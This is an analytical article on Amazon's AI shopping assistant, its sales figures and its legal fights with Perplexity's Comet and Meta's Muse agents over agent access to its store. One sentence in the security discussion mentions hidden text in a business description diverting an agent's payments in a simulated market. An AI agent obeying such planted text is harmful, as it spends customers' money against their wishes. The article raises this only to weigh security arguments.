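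The length of a visit could have a similar effect. Someone who spends half an hour in the store has more chances to ask a question and to buy something than someone who leaves after a minute.

The assistant's real effect could also be larger than 60%, if people mostly turned to it when they were stuck and would otherwise have been less likely to buy than other shoppers. This seems less likely for a question such as "Does this blender crush ice?", which people tend to ask when they are already considering a particular blender, but Amazon's figure doesn't rule it out.

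The figures on order size have the same problem, perhaps to a greater degree. People are more likely to want advice on a laptop than on bananas, so the assistant's users could have larger orders because of what they came to buy. The increase from over 40% in July to 50% in October could have come from a change in who used the assistant or what they were shopping for, so it doesn't show that the assistant got better at selling.

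Amazon often uses this kind of comparison. In its July results, it also said that customers who have tried Alexa+ sign up for Prime at a nearly 25% higher rate, but people interested in one Amazon service may simply be more interested in another.

### How a randomized test would work

To measure the assistant's effect on spending, Amazon would have to choose at random who gets it. For example, it could hide the assistant, including its answers in the search bar, from a random half of two million customers for three months. Each group would have about the same number of campers, laptop buyers and idle browsers, so any difference in spending too large to be due to chance would come from the assistant.

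The comparison has to include everyone in each group, including customers who had the assistant but never used it. Suppose customers with access spend an average of $102 and those without it spend $100. The assistant adds an average of $2 per customer with access. If a quarter of those customers use it, and it makes no difference to the rest, it adds an average of $8 per user.

Comparing users with non-users inside the first group could give a very different answer. If users spent $136 each and non-users about $91, the group's average could still be $102, but the comparison would suggest that the assistant raised spending by $45 per user, more than five times its real effect.

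The test would need to last for months because the assistant might lead people to buy sooner without buying more. If it persuades someone to order a blender today instead of next week, a one-day test would count an extra sale that a three-month test would not. Amazon should also subtract returns and count purchases made anywhere in the store, since a sale through the assistant may replace one through ordinary search. Assigning whole households would be better than assigning individuals, because family members may share an Echo.

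All of this would be normal for a large online store. Amazon has far more customers than such tests would need, and it may well have run them privately.

### The $12 billion estimate

"Incremental" sales are sales that wouldn't have happened without the assistant, so the $12 billion, unlike the 60%, is a claim about cause and effect. Amazon doesn't explain in its February results how it calculated the figure. It might come from a randomized test, or from a statistical model that tries to adjust for differences between users and non-users. A model can adjust for past spending, but it would have trouble adjusting for something Amazon may have no record of, such as a campsite booking.

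"Annualized" usually means a company has converted sales over a shorter period into a yearly rate. If Rufus had added $1 billion in December alone, the annualized figure would be $12 billion, even though December is an unusually busy month. Amazon doesn't give the period, so it's unclear from the phrase "incremental annualized sales last year" whether Rufus actually added that much during 2025.

Press reports were also unclear about the earlier forecast. PYMNTS quotes Jassy as predicting more than $10 billion in "incremental annualized sales" on the October 2025 call, while Fortune quotes the phrase as "annual incremental sales". The first is a rate and the second is a total. PYMNTS's version matches the wording Amazon used in February.

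It is also unclear what Amazon means by sales. When an outside seller sells a $50 blender in Amazon's store, Amazon's revenue is only the fees it charges the seller. If the $12 billion is the total customers paid, Amazon's revenue from those sales is less than $12 billion.

The size of the $12 billion estimate is plausible. Amazon's net sales in 2025 were $716.9 billion, or $588.2 billion without its cloud business, so the estimate is about 2% of non-cloud sales, or $40 for each of 300 million users. An amount that low suggests that Amazon didn't count everything Rufus users bought, but it could have counted the purchases they made through Rufus, including some they would have made anyway.

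Amazon also wrote that Rufus was "helping deliver" these sales, which allows for other causes. It didn't update the estimate in its July results.

### Field experiments at another retailer

The closest public evidence on cause and effect comes from a different store. In *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) analysed seven randomized experiments at a large online platform where shoppers buy directly from manufacturers. The platform, which the paper doesn't name, has hundreds of millions of buyers in more than 100 countries. It ran the experiments between September 2023 and June 2024. Each experiment added generative AI to one part of the business for a random group, with prices unchanged.

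The researchers had detailed sales data for five of the experiments.

| Where the platform used AI | What the comparison group got | Size | Change in sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before a purchase | An automatic message that no help was available | 44,614 shoppers | +16.3% |
| Interpreting searches | Basic translation of the search terms | 1,849,382 shoppers | +2.9% |
| Product descriptions | The existing description, if there was one | 4,772,937 shoppers | +2.1% |
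| Phone notifications | Messages written by staff | 13,715,528 shoppers | +1.6%, possibly chance |
| Titles of Google ads | The sellers' own titles | 1,244,016 products | −4.5%, possibly chance |

The chatbot experiment is the most relevant to Amazon's 60% figure. The platform randomly assigned shoppers to the chatbot or the automatic message only after they had asked for help with a product, so the two groups were equally interested in buying. The chatbot made shoppers 21.7% more likely to buy, raising the share who bought from about 6% to a little over 7%.

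If Amazon's assistant had the same 21.7% effect, it would explain only part of the 60%. Its users would also have to be about 31% more likely to buy than other shoppers before they asked it anything, since 1.217 times 1.31 is roughly 1.6.

The real effect at Amazon could easily be smaller. Being told that no help is available may annoy shoppers enough to put them off buying, which would make the chatbot look better by comparison. The researchers examined further experiments to address this objection. Shoppers who got the chatbot, with a human agent to take over when necessary, spent 11.5% more than those who got only human agents, although the evidence for this difference was weaker. Compared with no service, the combination raised sales by 25%.

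An assistant also has less to add to Amazon's product pages, which usually have bullet points and reviews. The platform studied had little or no written description for nearly half of the products it sold itself. AI-written descriptions there raised sales by 6.5% for products with fewer than 50 words of text, but made no significant difference for those with more. Newer and less active shoppers also benefited more from AI, while many of Amazon's customers have used its store for years.

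However, the chatbot dates from autumn 2023. Today's models are much more capable, and Amazon's assistant can also use a customer's order history and add items to the cart.

Experiments by Fang and colleagues give another reason to doubt that the assistant causes the 50% difference in order size. AI led more people to buy, but those who bought didn't spend significantly more. With the chatbot, the average order was 4.5% smaller, though that difference could be due to chance. An assistant that recommends products might affect order size more than one that answers questions, but the effect would have to be far larger than in these experiments to produce a 50% gap.

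The study also checked whether shoppers regretted their purchases, which Amazon's sales figures don't measure. A chatbot could raise sales by persuading people to buy things they later return. Return rates didn't rise, and they fell by 3.9% for the product descriptions and 11.4% for the notifications. Ratings rose slightly among shoppers who had used the chatbot.

The researchers estimate that AI added a total of about $5 in sales per shopper per year, of which the chatbot contributed between $1.31 and $1.64. They extended the results of short experiments to a full year and added them up, leaving out ad titles, where the estimate was negative. The $5 isn't comparable with Amazon's $40 per user, because people spent much less on the platform they studied. The typical shopper in the chatbot experiment bought nothing, and the average order among those who did buy was $27.

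In experiments elsewhere, AI that worked across a large part of the platform, in search or on product pages, raised sales by 2% to 3%. Amazon's $12 billion is about 2% of its sales outside the cloud business, which is similar to those results. The chatbot's much larger effect applied only to the small group of shoppers who asked for help.

The study isn't entirely independent, since one of its five authors worked for the platform and two consulted for it. The platform's managers also chose to try AI where they thought it was most promising. But the paper does report the experiments that didn't work, including the ad titles, where generative AI didn't increase sales. The effects can also be hard to measure. The notifications experiment included more than 13 million shoppers, but only 0.16% of them bought anything, so the researchers couldn't tell whether sales had risen.

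### The 2026 holiday season

Americans spent $15.6 billion online on Cyber Monday 2026, 9.5% more than the year before, according to Adobe data. It was the biggest online shopping day ever, according to *Cyber Monday online shopping hits record $15.6B* (Revell, 2026). *Cyber Monday raked in sales as shoppers sought out electronics* (James, 2026) reports that more consumers also used AI tools to shop.

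The two increases happened together, but AI may not have caused the extra spending. People who had already decided to buy a television may have used a chatbot to find a better price, in which case AI would have made them spend less. Total sales are a poor measure of how much such a tool helps shoppers.

The Adobe figures cover online shopping in general, so they don't show how Amazon's assistant performed. Amazon and Walmart reached eight in ten Black Friday buyers, but many of those buyers also shopped elsewhere, according to PYMNTS's *Black Friday Shoppers Hit Amazon and Walmart, Then Kept Shopping* (2026). This further complicates Amazon's comparison of users with non-users. Someone who asks Alexa for Shopping about headphones and then buys them at Walmart looks to Amazon like a user who didn't buy, while someone who asks ChatGPT before buying them at Amazon looks like a customer who didn't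 use AI.

Amazon's count of 400 million users covers a period that ends before the holidays. The company published its last holiday-quarter results in early February, so it will probably publish the next ones in February 2027.

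## Amazon's fight with Perplexity and Meta over outside agents

Some people would rather have another company's software shop for them on Amazon than use Alexa for Shopping. Amazon has tried to keep two of these agents out of its store. In November 2025 it sued Perplexity, an AI startup, over the assistant in its Comet browser, and in September 2026 it blocked Meta's new agent, Muse. The two agents do similar jobs, but Comet runs on the customer's own computer and Muse runs in Meta's cloud, which could make a large difference in court.

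### The suit over Comet

Comet works much like Google Chrome but has an optional AI agent, which the courts call the Assistant. A customer who is logged in to Amazon can tell the Assistant to find a product and buy it.

According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity both before and after Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products weren't allowed in the Amazon store. Amazon wanted the Assistant to identify itself in the user-agent string, a short line of text that a browser sends to a website to show what software is visiting. Amazon had said it would use the string to block the Assistant, and Perplexity declined to provide it. Amazon also tried technical blocks and a letter demanding that Perplexity stop, but neither worked.

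Amazon then sued Perplexity in a federal court in California under both the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking law, and California's equivalent. Perplexity published a reply accusing Amazon of bullying and of putting its advertising ahead of customers' rights, Futurism reported.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, a temporary order that applies during the case. She thought the question was close, but found that Amazon would probably win because Perplexity had permission from customers but not from Amazon. The order barred Perplexity from using AI agents in the protected parts of Amazon's systems, and from creating or taking over Amazon accounts for that purpose, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. Perplexity also had to destroy the Amazon data it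 had obtained.

Chesney delayed the order for a week so that Perplexity could ask the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, to step in. The appeals court paused it just before it was due to take effect on 17 March, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). The pause lasted until the court decided the appeal, so the injunction never applied. (Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, writes that it had kept the Assistant out of Amazon accounts, which seems to be a mistake.)

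### What happens when Comet shops

The appeal depended on which computers communicated with each other. The judges thought *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) explained this most clearly. The digital rights group EFF, Firefox maker Mozilla and three other organisations filed the brief in support of Perplexity.

Suppose a customer asks the Assistant to find AA batteries on Amazon. Roughly the following happens:

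1. The browser on the customer's computer requests a page from Amazon's server and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers with the customer's request.
3. Perplexity's AI systems work out what to do next, such as click on a particular pack, and send that instruction back to the customer's computer.
4. The Assistant clicks on the pack in the browser, which then requests the next page from Amazon.

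The cycle repeats until the task is finished. Perplexity's servers guide every step, but only the customer's browser exchanges data with Amazon.

According to EFF, the customer's Amazon password also stays on the customer's computer, as does the cookie Amazon issues at login, a string of characters that lets its servers recognise the customer on the next visit. Chrome and Firefox handle logins the same way.

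Some private information may still leave the customer's computer. If a customer asks the Assistant to reorder something, it may have to open their order history, and Perplexity's servers would presumably receive a screenshot of that page.

### Who "accessed" Amazon?

Shortly after the appeal hearing, Kerr (2026) described the basic issue in *AI Agents and the CFAA* as whether an AI company commits a federal hacking crime when its agent helps a customer on Amazon at the customer's request but over Amazon's objection.

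To win its civil claim, Amazon had to prove each of these points, as listed in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*:

- Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer.
- It did so without authorization, or went beyond the authorization it had.
- It obtained information that way.
- The information came from a "protected computer", a term broad enough to include computers used in interstate commerce.
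- The losses came to at least $5,000 within a year.

The judges concentrated on the first point. At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the customer might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then entered Amazon's computers itself, according to Stockopedia. Tung thought much of the case depended on finding the right analogy. Judge John Hinderaker said the 1986 law wasn't really designed for AI.

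On 4 August 2026, the panel rejected the idea that Perplexity had accessed Amazon's servers. Judge Milan Smith's opinion started from *Van Buren v. United States*, a 2021 Supreme Court case that treats access as entering a computer system or part of one. He reasoned that Perplexity's servers hadn't entered Amazon's because they communicated only with the customer's computer.

Smith then considered whether the Assistant had accessed Amazon's computers. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes a passage that describes the Assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". This doesn't settle the case by itself, because the legal definition of "whoever" includes companies, and Perplexity could still have been the one using the tool.

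The court's decision therefore depended on its finding that the customer was using the Assistant to enter Amazon. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but Smith concluded that this alone didn't amount to gaining entry. Perplexity had compared the Assistant to Safari filling in an address at checkout. Amazon argued that the Assistant does far more than that, and the court didn't decide which side was right.

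Smith also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts interpret a genuinely ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. The CFAA has the same meaning in civil and criminal cases, so interpreting it broadly in Amazon's favour could have exposed customers to prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access. This is a persuasive reason for caution, since those customers were only shopping with their own accounts.

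Amazon's claim under California law failed for the same reason. The state defines access more broadly and includes causing input to a computer, but the court found that the customer caused the input.

### The paper towel problem

Amazon asked for a new hearing before 11 of the court's judges. Its petition, which FindLaw dates to 18 August, gives the example of a customer who tells the Assistant only to "order paper towels". Perplexity's software then chooses Amazon, uses the customer's stored login and clicks through to the checkout. In that case, Amazon wrote, "the user never chose to visit the Amazon store", according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*.

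The example weakens the comparison with an ordinary browser, which goes where its user sends it. But the customer has at least chosen to log in to Amazon through Comet and give the Assistant a shopping task. Similarly, a friend sent out for paper towels with a customer's loyalty cards for several shops is still running the customer's errand, even though the customer hasn't chosen the shop. However, a friend usually has no business interest in which shop gets the order.

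On 10 September, the court refused a new hearing, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), so the August decision stood.

Even with a strong legal claim, Amazon would have had to show that it would probably suffer harm that money couldn't repair, and that an injunction would be fair to both companies and in the public interest. Amazon argued that the Assistant might not find the best price or product. The judges considered this harm rather abstract, because customers who had chosen the Assistant would blame it for a bad choice. They also found little evidence for Amazon's security concerns, and thought an injunction would restrict customers' choice and hold back a new technology.

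### Why the Facebook case didn't decide it

Amazon's main precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2016. Power Ventures ran a service that combined people's social media accounts, and users willingly gave it their Facebook logins. The company continued after Facebook told it to stop. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the court held that Facebook could withdraw Power's permission to enter Facebook's systems even though the users had agreed.

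That sounds much like the dispute over Comet. Perplexity's position was closer in one respect to a 2022 case about BrandTotal's browser extension, which Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) also discusses.

| Software | What it did | What contacted the website | Result under the CFAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power Ventures | Caused messages to be sent on Facebook | Power's own systems | Power was liable |
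| BrandTotal's extension | Passively collected data that Meta had already sent to the user | The user's browser | The court declined to extend liability to the extension |
| Comet's Assistant | Navigates Amazon's store and buys products | The customer's browser | Perplexity is unlikely to be liable |

The Assistant does much more than BrandTotal's extension, but it shares the feature that mattered most to the judges. They also pointed out that the Power Ventures decision was mostly about permission. The court in 2016 had assumed, without examining the question closely, that Power accessed Facebook.

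Power Ventures therefore remains a useful precedent for websites. If an outside company's own computers access a store's systems, the store may still be able to withdraw permission under the CFAA, even if its customers object. McCarthy, who had called Chesney's decision "a shockingly poor effort", welcomed the new ruling but noted that it didn't overturn Power Ventures as some people had hoped.

### What Amazon could still argue

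The August decision was about a temporary order, so the court assessed only Amazon's chances of winning on the evidence so far. It said it wasn't creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". It left open whether an AI company would be responsible if it had more control over its agent, or if its servers communicated directly with the website. According to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026), the court also didn't decide whether Perplexity lacked authorization or whether Amazon had proved enough loss.

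In a footnote, they added that Amazon could still regulate access to its store through its terms of service. Those terms could matter a lot, as an earlier dispute between LinkedIn and the data company hiQ shows. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit ruled that hiQ's collection of information from public LinkedIn pages didn't count as access without authorization under the CFAA. LinkedIn still won, because the lower court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban, Ropes & Gray reports.

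A contract normally binds only those who agreed to it. Amazon's customers have accepted its Conditions of Use, but to win a contract claim against Perplexity, Amazon would need to show that Perplexity had accepted them too. Amazon could instead use a related claim such as tortious interference, which can cover causing someone else to break a contract. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) lists other possible claims, including trespass to chattels (interference with someone's property) and violation of the federal ban on getting around technical protections for copyrighted works.

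Amazon might have a simpler contract claim against the customers themselves, though suing them would make little business sense. Law professor Eric Goldman asks about the customers' legal position in comments published with McCarthy's article. He also recalls *Ticketmaster v. RMG*, a 2007 case about software that ticket brokers used to buy scarce seats. Ticketmaster won against the software company on several legal grounds, even though, as Goldman understands the facts, the brokers operated the software. Amazon could hope for a similar result against Perplexity.

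### The block on Muse

Meta launched Muse, an AI agent, in the United States on 8 September 2026. Customers can ask it to send an email, book a trip or buy something, either in its own app or on WhatsApp. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), each person's agent runs on its own virtual machine, a separate computer simulated by software in Meta's cloud. Muse can therefore keep working after the customer closes the app. It asks for approval before a purchase and can pay with a one-time card number, which hides the customer's real card number from the shop.

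Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Meta's AI assistant, Muse, and Meta declined. Amazon began blocking Muse on the evening of Sunday 20 September, and Bishop (2026) reported the block that night in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*.

Amazon showed a popup to people who sent Muse to shop on its site: "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use" (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Amazon also reminded customers in the popup that they had agreed to those conditions, the same contract the Ninth Circuit had mentioned in its footnote.

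Amazon didn't need a court's permission to do this. The August decision means hacking law probably doesn't forbid customers from using Comet on Amazon, but it doesn't require Amazon to let every agent in. A store's technical defences may matter more than legal action. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing, yet Amazon evidently recognised it. Muse may be easier to spot because its requests come from Meta's cloud, whereas Comet's come from the customer's own computer.

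Muse could also be in a weaker legal position than Comet. Comet reached Amazon through the customer's computer, which protected Perplexity, while Muse's browser contacts Amazon from a machine that Meta runs. In its analysis of the August decision, Cooley warned that agents carry more risk if they don't use the customer's computer as a relay. Meta had also continued after Amazon objected, as Power Ventures did after Facebook objected.

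Meta would probably reply that each virtual machine works for one customer and follows that customer's instructions. Goldman's comments on the Perplexity decision suggest a possible precedent in the Cablevision case, which involved a video recorder that a company ran remotely for its subscribers. The court held that the subscribers made the recordings because they pressed the button. If a court took the same view of Muse, it might not matter who owned the computer. But Cablevision's subscribers chose which programme to record, while someone who asks Muse for paper towels may leave the choice of product to Meta's software.

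### Amazon's objections and Meta's answer

Amazon's most serious accusation is that Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods" because the details go into secure storage, where the agent can use them without seeing them.

These accounts are broadly consistent. Amazon objects that Meta stores the details, and Meta confirms this but says Muse can't read them. That restriction should help protect passwords if someone tricks the agent, but it doesn't stop a tricked agent from buying the wrong thing while logged in. Meta has therefore added a second agent, Sentinel, which must approve anything Muse sends to the internet and can ask the customer for permission.

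The arrangement still requires customers to trust Meta. The company planned to introduce a more private version later in 2026 that would encrypt the whole virtual machine with a key that only the customer has, "so not even Meta can access it". By EFF's description, the Amazon password never reaches Perplexity, so Comet's arrangement is better on this point.

Amazon also accuses Muse of scraping account data, according to Business Insider reporting cited by Constantin. An agent has to read some account pages to place an order, so what Meta does with the information matters more. Meta says it doesn't share a person's conversations or the data on their virtual machine with its advertising systems. But it can train its AI models on people's interactions with Muse unless they opt out. Meta doesn't explain in its announcement whether those interactions include the Amazon pages that Muse reads.

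The complaint about identification is harder for Meta to answer. Amazon says Meta never told it that Muse would enter the store. Meta promises customers a full record of what Muse has done and plans to do, but its announcement includes nothing similar for shops. Meta didn't respond when Bloomberg, Business Insider and GeekWire asked about the block.

Amazon's remaining objection is that agents bypass its store's personalisation and show people products without regard to their shopping history. This could well happen. A customer who always buys fragrance-free detergent might get a scented one because Muse found it cheaper. But Muse also has its own memory, and a customer who dislikes its choices can reject the purchase or stop using it. The Ninth Circuit was unimpressed by a similar argument in the Perplexity case, and the argument seems even weaker as a reason to overrule a customer who has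 already decided to use Muse.

### Amazon's new complaint against Perplexity

On 21 September, the day after it began blocking Muse, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the Perplexity case. Amazon accused Perplexity of misleading the Ninth Circuit and said Perplexity's own servers contradicted what the company had told the judges. Constantin reports that Amazon now relies on contract law rather than hacking law.

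The accusation's importance depends on what Amazon can prove. The August decision rests on the finding that Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. If they did, Comet would look more like Power Ventures, and Amazon might revive its CFAA claim. If the alleged false statement concerned something else, it would probably damage Perplexity's credibility more than its legal defence.

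Perplexity's position on the hacking claim has been consistent. In March it argued that "the only relevant access to Amazon's servers" was by Comet's users, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). That argument won the appeal, but it may not help Perplexity much against a contract claim if customers promised Amazon not to use unauthorised agents.

The case is back in Chesney's court, which has not yet held a trial, so Amazon's statement about Perplexity's servers remains an allegation.

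### Who should choose the shopper's helper?

Perplexity says the dispute is about customers' rights. A person can ask a relative to order something from their Amazon account, and someone who finds the store hard to use may benefit a lot from that help. It is hard to see why software should need Amazon's approval just because it does the same job faster. The argument is strongest when the customer names the product, checks the order and pays for it.

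EFF also worries that if the CFAA covered any tool a website's owner disliked, companies would have a veto over how the public uses their sites. It points out that most Amazon pages are open to anyone, though this matters less for order history and checkout, which require a login. The issue extends beyond shopping, and SCC Online reports that organisations representing airlines, news publishers and retailers filed briefs in the appeal.

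Amazon argues that it owns the store and can set conditions for entering it. Goldman writes that Amazon made it very clear it didn't want these agents, and that websites need some power to keep out hostile visitors. But he expects websites to claim more of that power than they need. If every website could attach legally binding limits to ordinary browsing, people might break rules they had never read by using their usual software.

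Security is Amazon's best reason for wanting some control. An agent logged in to someone's account can spend money, and in the simulated market described earlier, hidden text in a business's description could divert an agent's payments. Amazon has to deal with customers who blame it for unwanted orders, and it can investigate those orders more easily if it can tell when an agent placed them. The court found that Amazon had little evidence of such harm from Comet, too little to justify a ban, but the danger could still be real.

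This is a good argument for making agents identify themselves, but a weaker one for excluding them. Amazon linked the two when it told Perplexity that it would use the identification to block the Assistant. Agents that identified themselves would then be the first to lose access, while disguised ones might get through. A store could reasonably demand identification if it also committed to admitting agents that met published security standards. Without that commitment, Perplexity's refusal is understandable, even though it means Amazon knows less about who is using its customers' accounts.

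### Does Amazon follow its own rule?

Amazon spokesperson Lara Hendrickson told Bloomberg that apps that buy from other businesses for their customers should be open about it and let those businesses decide whether to take part. She compared such apps to food delivery services and online travel agencies.

This fairly describes what many small retailers wanted from Buy for Me, the Amazon feature that places orders on other shops' websites. Hendrickson's comparison arguably fits Buy for Me better than it fits Muse, because Amazon, like a delivery app, displays another business's products to the public and takes orders for them, whereas Muse acts for one person who already has an account at the store.

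Amazon followed the first half of its own rule poorly, since several retailers learned they were in the programme only when strange orders arrived. Amazon gave these retailers no advance notice, though it seems to have expected Meta to tell it about Muse beforehand.

Amazon gives other businesses more choice about participating than Meta does. It lets retailers opt out, while Meta refused a similar request from Amazon. But Amazon still falls short of its own standard of respecting other businesses' decisions. It should have asked retailers before including them, particularly shops such as Bobo Design Studio that had deliberately stayed off Amazon.

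Amazon could also point out that Comet and Muse enter customers' password-protected Amazon accounts, which contain years of orders and saved payment methods. Buy for Me apparently doesn't need an account at the other shop, so it exposes less private information. This makes Amazon's security objection to outside agents more consistent with its own conduct than its objection about consent. The difference doesn't answer retailers who mainly objected to Amazon selling their products at all.

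The August decision may not protect Amazon's own Buy for Me feature. Buy for Me presumably runs on Amazon's computers, which would then communicate directly with the retailer's website, an arrangement the Ninth Circuit left open when it ruled for Perplexity. The hiQ decision would probably protect Amazon when it reads public product pages, but a retailer that had told Amazon to stay away might have a better argument about the checkout. eWeek's *Amazon’s AI Shopping Tool Faces Retailer Backlash Over Website Scraping* raises the same questions about consent and data ownership that Amazon now puts to others.

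Amazon's inconsistency doesn't prove that its complaints about Perplexity and Meta are wrong. A shop owner who wants Buy for Me to be opt-in would have to accept that Amazon can refuse Muse on the same principle, unless giant stores should be treated differently from small ones. There may be a case for that, since customers can easily do without one stationery shop but many rely on Amazon. But it would be a case for special duties on large platforms, which neither the CFAA nor Amazon's Conditions of Use provides a good way to settle.

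## Amazon's strategy and its rivals

Walmart, Best Buy and the e-commerce platform Shopify all accept Muse, the agent that Amazon blocked, according to *Amazon CEO says shopping agents like Meta's Muse 'not great'* (Herrera, 2026). Amazon would rather have people use Alexa for Shopping in its store, and chief executive Andy Jassy explained why on a call with investors on 29 October 2026.

### Jassy's case for Amazon's own agent

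Jassy calls assistants that work across many shops, such as Muse and ChatGPT, "horizontal agents". He told investors that few customers do much shopping with them, and called the experience "still not great" and no easier than going straight to a shop. Constantin reports that Jassy expects Alexa for Shopping to be the main agent people use in Amazon's store.

His main reason is that Amazon already has a customer's purchase history, delivery address and payment details. Someone who wants the same dog treats as last month can order them from Amazon in one click, but would first have to tell an outside agent which treats they buy, where they live and how they want to pay. Part of this advantage disappears after the first order, because Muse has a memory and can store payment details, but years of past orders are harder to replace.

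In February, Jassy argued more broadly that shoppers want a broad selection, low prices, fast delivery and a retailer they can trust to take care of them, according to Retail Brew (2026). In his view, horizontal agents are fairly good at bringing together products from many shops, but retailers are much better at all four. This is a good reason to buy from Amazon but a weaker reason to use its agent, because Muse's users would also get Amazon's prices and delivery if Muse could order from Amazon.

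Jassy has complained since October 2025 that outside agents get prices and other details wrong. In April 2026 he compared them to early search engines, which got better over time at sending people to online stores, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Says Rufus Gives It an Edge in Agentic Commerce Race*. Amazon may have made the problem worse for its own products in November 2025, when it told the software that fetches live information for ChatGPT to stay off its site. That can't be the only cause, since Jassy's complaints began earlier.

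Another reason analysts usually give is that people who send an agent to the store don't see the ads there. EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* argues that Amazon is fighting to control the whole shopping experience, including the ads.

### Has Amazon agreed terms with anyone?

Amazon has apparently not yet partnered with other companies on their AI agents, although Jassy has said for a year that he expects it to. In October 2025 he told investors that Amazon was talking to other companies about their agents, according to Modern Retail's *Amazon CEO expects to ‘find ways’ to partner with third-party AI* (2025). He mentioned talks again in April 2026, and in October he said "we anticipate working with horizontal agents". None of these reports names a partner or gives a date.

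Amazon's closest tie is with OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. On 27 February 2026, the two announced a partnership that included a $50 billion investment by Amazon. In *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*, Forrester speculated about several possible results, including an Amazon buy button in ChatGPT. EMARKETER's *Amazon’s ChatGPT ad buy reveals a bigger strategy*, published after the launch of Alexa for Shopping, describes a deal that covers cloud computing and customised AI models for Amazon's apps. The article does not mention permission for ChatGPT to shop in Amazon's store.

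The same article reports that Amazon has begun buying ads in ChatGPT, though it refuses to let ChatGPT read its product pages. The two policies are compatible because a person who clicks on an ad arrives in Amazon's store, where Amazon can show them more ads and its own assistant.

### Does Amazon plan to block Google and OpenAI?

TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* ran in September 2026 under a headline saying that Amazon planned to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents as well as Meta's. The article itself says only that Amazon "is actively working" to block them, and it quotes no Amazon statement that names Google or OpenAI.

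"Plans" is also misleading because Amazon had restricted software from both companies by November 2025. It used robots.txt, a public file that lists the parts of a website that automated visitors should avoid. Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks more of OpenAI’s ChatGPT web crawlers* (2025) found that Amazon had added two OpenAI programs to the file. One fetches live information when someone asks ChatGPT a question, and the other supports OpenAI's search engine. Amazon had already barred the crawler that collects OpenAI's training data, and had taken steps against crawlers from Google, Meta and Perplexity.

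These rules aren't legally binding, and software can ignore them, according to EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises*. Still, OpenAI's agent couldn't shop at Amazon when a reviewer tested it for TechRadar's *I tried to get ChatGPT Agent (and Gemini) to shop on Amazon*. When asked to buy treats, the agent got one error page after another, but it had no trouble with the same request at PetSmart.

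Amazon already blocks some of Google's and OpenAI's software, but it doesn't seem to have announced the plan described in the headline. A permanent ban would also be hard to reconcile with Jassy's remarks a month later.

### One order through a checkout protocol

An agent can shop on an ordinary website by looking at pages and clicking buttons, as Comet and Amazon's Buy for Me do. This is awkward because the pages are designed for people. A checkout protocol instead gives the agent and the shop a standard set of messages for placing an order.

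Suppose someone asks an assistant for a rucksack that costs less than $70 and fits a laptop. The shop and prices are invented, and the details vary between protocols, but an order might go like this:

1. **Finding the product.** The shop has sent the assistant's company a product feed in a standard format. The assistant finds a suitable rucksack there for $60.
2. **Checking the order.** The shopper picks the navy version. The assistant sends the shop the item number and delivery address, and the shop replies that navy is in stock. Delivery costs $5 and tax $4.80, which brings the total to $69.80.
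3. **Approval.** The assistant shows the shopper the total and asks whether to go ahead.
4. **Payment.** A payment company issues a token, a code that works only at this shop and only up to $69.80. The assistant passes on the token, so the shop never receives the card number.
5. **Confirmation.** The shop charges the token and returns an order number. It can later send tracking updates in the same way.

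The second step addresses Jassy's complaint about wrong prices, because the total comes from the shop at the time of the order. But the protocol doesn't help the assistant choose a good rucksack, and it can't correct a shop's false claim that the bag is waterproof.

A shared protocol also saves work. If five assistants each used their own system, linking them all to 1,000 shops would take 5,000 connections. With one standard, each shop and each assistant builds only one connection, for a total of 1,005. A shop that adopts a protocol doesn't have to accept every agent that uses it, so Amazon could adopt one and still refuse Muse.

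### What happened to ChatGPT's checkout

OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in September 2025, using a protocol it had developed with the payment company Stripe. People could buy from Etsy sellers without leaving ChatGPT, and more than a million Shopify merchants would follow "soon", according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI made the protocol open source so other companies could use it. It planned to take a cut of each sale, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI scales back its integrated commerce plans* (2026).

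The million merchants expected to sell through ChatGPT never joined. In March 2026, Shopify's president said that only about a dozen of its merchants were selling through AI tools, including ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*. OpenAI removed Instant Checkout on 4 March, a little over five months after launching it.

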